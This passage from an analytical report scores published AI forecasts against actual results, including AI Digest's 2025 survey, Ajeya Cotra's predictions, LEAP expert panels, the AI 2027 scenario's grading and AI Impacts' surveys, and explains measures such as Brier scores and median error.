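Sceptics can make a prediction hard to refute by adding conditions, just as optimists can by using vague words. A reader of Taylor's 2023 review was 65% confident that, without a major breakthrough, AI wouldn't win Olympiad gold if it trained on only about as many mathematics problems as a human contestant sees. The gold in 2025 doesn't refute this, because nobody trains leading models on so few problems. The condition makes it a prediction about how efficiently AI learns, which is a legitimate subject but different from what AI can do.

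In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends his own failure to foresee recent progress by arguing that hardly anyone predicted how far neural networks would advance after 2012. Yudkowsky expected great advances, but from a revolutionary discovery instead of larger networks. Ray Kurzweil, one of the few who did foresee the outcome, had also made many other confident predictions. Aaronson's defence involves the same kind of selection as Taylor's list, but in the other direction. After a success, people remember the forecaster who predicted it and forget that person's other predictions, but a fair score for Kurzweil would have to include them all.

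## Numerical forecasts and expert surveys scored against results

Surveys avoid much of the selection bias in lists of remembered predictions, because everyone answers the same questions in advance and the organisers score all the answers. Several surveys about AI can now be scored, at least in part. Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead were often fairly close, but those of AI companies' revenue were too low by almost half. Two groups surveyed in the same winter gave dates 12 years apart for the arrival of human-level AI.

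### Three ways to score a forecast

When many people forecast a number, the usual summary is the median, which has as many answers above it as below. Its error is its distance from the result, but that distance means little without a starting point. In one survey the median forecast for OSWorld was 60% and the result was 72.6%, an error of 12.6 points. The best score when people answered was 24.5%, so they had foreseen

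(60 − 24.5) ÷ (72.6 − 24.5) = 74%

of the rise. A ratio works better for revenue, which tends to grow by multiplication. A forecast of $16 billion against a result of $30.4 billion is 53% of the true figure.

Some forecasters also give an interval. If someone gives many 80% intervals, about four in five should contain the result, and a much lower share suggests overconfidence. Very wide intervals are likely to contain the result, so their width matters too.

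For yes-or-no questions, the standard measure is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)².

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and *o* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A survey by AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models by the end of 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as yes, so the mean Brier score of these medians is

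(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% every time. However, the survey's organisers had planned to leave the weapons question unscored. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explained that OpenAI had changed how it rated that risk, which made the question ambiguous. Without it, the mean is 0.14, a respectable score. With so few questions, one disputed ruling can turn a good record into a bad one.

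### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, most of whom found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
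|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
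| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. Most respondents gave no interval, so this figure covers only the more careful minority. The OSWorld figure may be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

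**FrontierMath.** The median forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. That was already above the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were somewhat too high, and the overall median fell between these low and high forecasts.

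**SWE-bench Verified** was the only benchmark on which respondents forecast too high a score. Some argued that developers would train their models specifically for it, and others that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI found both arguments reasonable and was puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, since it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty tasks a much more likely explanation. It implies that a model with no inside knowledge of the tests could score at most about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% was probably out of reach.

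**Cybench.** Epoch AI suggests two reasons why respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low. Some thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a good score in hacking might attract scrutiny. The survey's starting figure probably contributed too. It gave the best score as 35% because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, the median would have been 72% and the error would have been half as large.

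Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld expected models to struggle with screenshots, but much of the benchmark turned out to be possible without using the graphical interface. Scores from before and after July 2025 are also not fully comparable, because the developers changed most of the tasks that month.

**RE-Bench.** The outcome covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better. Unusually for a benchmark, RE-Bench has human scores for comparison. METR tested 70 skilled engineers with eight hours per task, and their median score was 0.66 and their 90th percentile 1.22. A score of 1.13 would be well above the median and not far below the top 10%. But some AI results on RE-Bench take the best of many attempts. Anthropic's 0.61 at the end of 2024 came from 128 half-hour attempts at each task,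 while the best of eight human attempts scored 1.27.

**Revenue.** "Annualised" revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Some respondents may have forecast the total for the year instead, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of why the forecasts were too low. Of the 33 people who gave reasons for their revenue forecast, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was a bigger problem, because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

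### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. Her own review in Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had expected revenue of only about $17 billion. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year:

| Quantity | Latest value | Median | 20th to 80th percentile |
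|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Combined annualised revenue, same three companies | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | not given |
| Americans naming technology as the main problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |

She calls the revenue forecast roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. A scorer should use $110 billion, since that is the stated median.

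Cotra's time-horizon forecast looked too low within weeks. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to the forecast 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and METR's February estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 accounted for 1.3 of them. On 5 March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours by the end of the year, on the kind of software tasks METR uses.

The November account of METR's longer tasks put recent models at about a working week, or 40 hours. If that corresponds to a 50% success rate, the result is at the upper end of Cotra's January range, and her March revision may have been too large. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, as Cotra had expected it would have to.

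Her January list also included five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. The text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, mentioned in the previous section, was one of the harder ones. In August Planned Obsolescence (2026) carried her second revision, which she had prepared with much help from two AI models:

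| Field | Task at 80% | August verdict | Task at 20% | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | done | *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player | not done |
| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 | not done |
| Video | coherent four-minute film | close | festival-quality film of over ten minutes | not done |
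| Making games | simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | acclaimed-quality game | not done |
| Mathematics | hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | done | publishable research paper | ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table is weak support for that. She expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August the count was roughly three and perhaps one. If the year ends with exactly four and one, her mean Brier score will be

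(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16,

which is the score to expect from someone whose 80% and 20% forecasts are well judged. Ten tasks are also too few to distinguish good judgement from moderate caution. She notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Some of these verdicts are more reliable than others. A perfect Olympiad score is easy to verify, but Cotra judged the wedding-planning prediction partly on not having heard of a wedding planned entirely by AI, which is better evidence of whether people use AI this way than of whether it can do the task.

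Cotra also gave a 5% chance that, by the end of 2026, an AI would achieve ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the world's leading expert, at a comparable cost and speed. This is close to the strongest claims in this report. If no AI does this by then, her Brier score on the question will be 0.0025, while someone who was 95% sure it would happen would score 0.90. That outcome would be strong evidence against the confident forecaster, but it couldn't show whether 5% was too high.

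### Expert panels and near-term benchmarks

In spring 2026, participants in LEAP, the expert panel whose definition of AGI appears earlier, forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public.

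On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, results would reach the experts' end-of-year median of 3.4 hours in less than a month. The experts' median is therefore very probably too low, although METR's suite had become unreliable for such strong models.

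The same panelists predicted when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above the Mythos result, which would take about ten months at the seven-month rate. The experts' median will be right only if progress slows sharply.

Expert forecasts on an earlier LEAP question proved wrong even faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The problems change each quarter, so later scores could be lower, but the institute says the result for this question will be at least 33%.

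The institute also reports that experts in its earlier work underestimated benchmark progress. That work includes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts in 2022 about AI and other dangers and tried to persuade each other. Those forecasts came before ChatGPT, so the experts' caution can't simply be a reaction to the publicity that followed it.

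### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, written by members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with the results. They scored each by its pace, where 1 means that progress was on schedule and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change the scenario expected in 12 months takes

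12 ÷ 0.65 = 18.5 months.

If the rate continued, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. To see how the averages can differ, suppose one category has four predictions, all exactly on pace, and another has a single prediction at a pace of 0.3. The average of the categories is 0.65, but the average of the five predictions is 0.86. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer categories, which makes sense if the predictions within a category are nearly the same. They wrote the scenario they were grading, but this choice lowered its score. A note added in July, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data, raised the overall figure to about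 75%.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The earlier forecasts had relied on time horizons, and nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

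A larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. The speed-up due to AI would then be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI progress can be behind the scenario on benchmark scores and still ahead on this measure, which concerns the speed of progress. But the new figure relies on one company and on METR's guess about the cause, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

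### Every task and every occupation

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose surveys Katja Grace has led since 2016. They go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey of 2023, with 2,778 respondents. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to do the following:

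- build a payment-processing website from scratch without help;
- create a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician;
- download a language model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, without help.

AI has very probably achieved the third already. Fine-tuning a small language model is one of the RE-Bench tasks, and by the end of 2025 the average AI score on five of those tasks was higher than an expert's reference solution scored. AI could probably build the website too. Cotra's March review describes agents writing a C compiler and converting a large game to run on another system. Both are bigger jobs than most payment sites, although they had unusually precise specifications. Judging the song would require a blind listening test, and the result would depend on the listeners and the musician.

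Early success on two of the three is consistent with the forecast, since a 50% chance by 2028 includes the possibility of success in 2025 or 2026. The early results suggest the researchers were somewhat cautious about these tasks, but a fair check would cover every milestone in the survey, including any that AI hasn't reached.

The surveys also ask when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the most recent survey, gives the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance:

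| Year of survey | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Nobody can score these dates yet, but in eight years the expected date moved 19 years closer, with each survey giving an earlier date than the one before. The earliest respondents probably gave dates that were too late, unless later respondents have overreacted to recent models.

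The 2023 survey gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was still 56 years in the next survey, which gave 2042 for every task and 2098 for the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job made up of those tasks. Slow adoption by businesses, which the RAND review offers as part of the explanation, isn't an obvious cause, because the question was whether occupations could be automated, not whether employers would automate them. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

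Both dates come from the same survey, so a writer can make Suleyman look reasonable by quoting 2042 or absurd by quoting 2098. Both dates include physical work, so neither is a forecast of what he predicted. The 2023 respondents also gave, on average, a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

### Does the type of question explain the errors?

The results so far suggest that people forecast benchmarks well, underestimate commercial use and disagree widely about human-level AI. Parts of this pattern depend on who answered and when.

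Errors in forecasts of **benchmark scores** are more consistent in size than in direction. The AI Digest median was too low on four benchmarks and too high on one. *AI 2027*'s forecasts were too high, while those of LEAP's experts were too low. These groups' different outlooks could explain the difference, but timing matters too. Cotra made forecasts in both years, and hers were mostly too high for 2025 and too low on time horizons for 2026. Several people she respected had told her before publication that her 2026 forecasts were probably too optimistic. A tester therefore can't safely correct a benchmark forecast by assuming that forecasters always err in the same direction.

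The survey of 421 people provides limited evidence about **commercial use**. They all forecast the same revenue figure for the same year, so one exceptional year for two companies would make nearly all of them wrong. Cotra's low forecast isn't independent support, because she was one of the 421. The forecasts were still too low after correcting the starting figure, and only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result, so respondents were also overconfident. But they didn't underestimate every effect of AI outside the laboratory, since they expected public concern about technology to reach more than three times its actual level.

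The evidence of disagreement is strongest for human-level AI. AI Digest and AI Impacts both surveyed people around December 2024 and used nearly the same definition, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected this by 2030, while the AI Impacts date was 2042. Some of the gap may come from how each survey asked questions and combined the answers, but the respondents also differed greatly. AI Digest's readers follow news about rapid progress, and most of them took the risk of catastrophe seriously. AI Impacts invited published researchers, about 10% of whom replied, and probably had too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

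Accuracy on benchmark questions doesn't settle who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI compared AI Digest's respondents who expected it by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. People can also agree on next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

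Newer evidence hasn't ended such disagreements. After METR's report on Anthropic, the November update's writers all thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi put the chance at somewhat under 50% after reading the same report. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies first described their internal progress.

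Forecasts of results on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would be more useful for judging Suleyman's prediction, because they concern paid work and people could score them within a year. Researchers could ask the same forecasters when they expect human-level AI, then check whether those who forecast the results accurately favour earlier or later dates.
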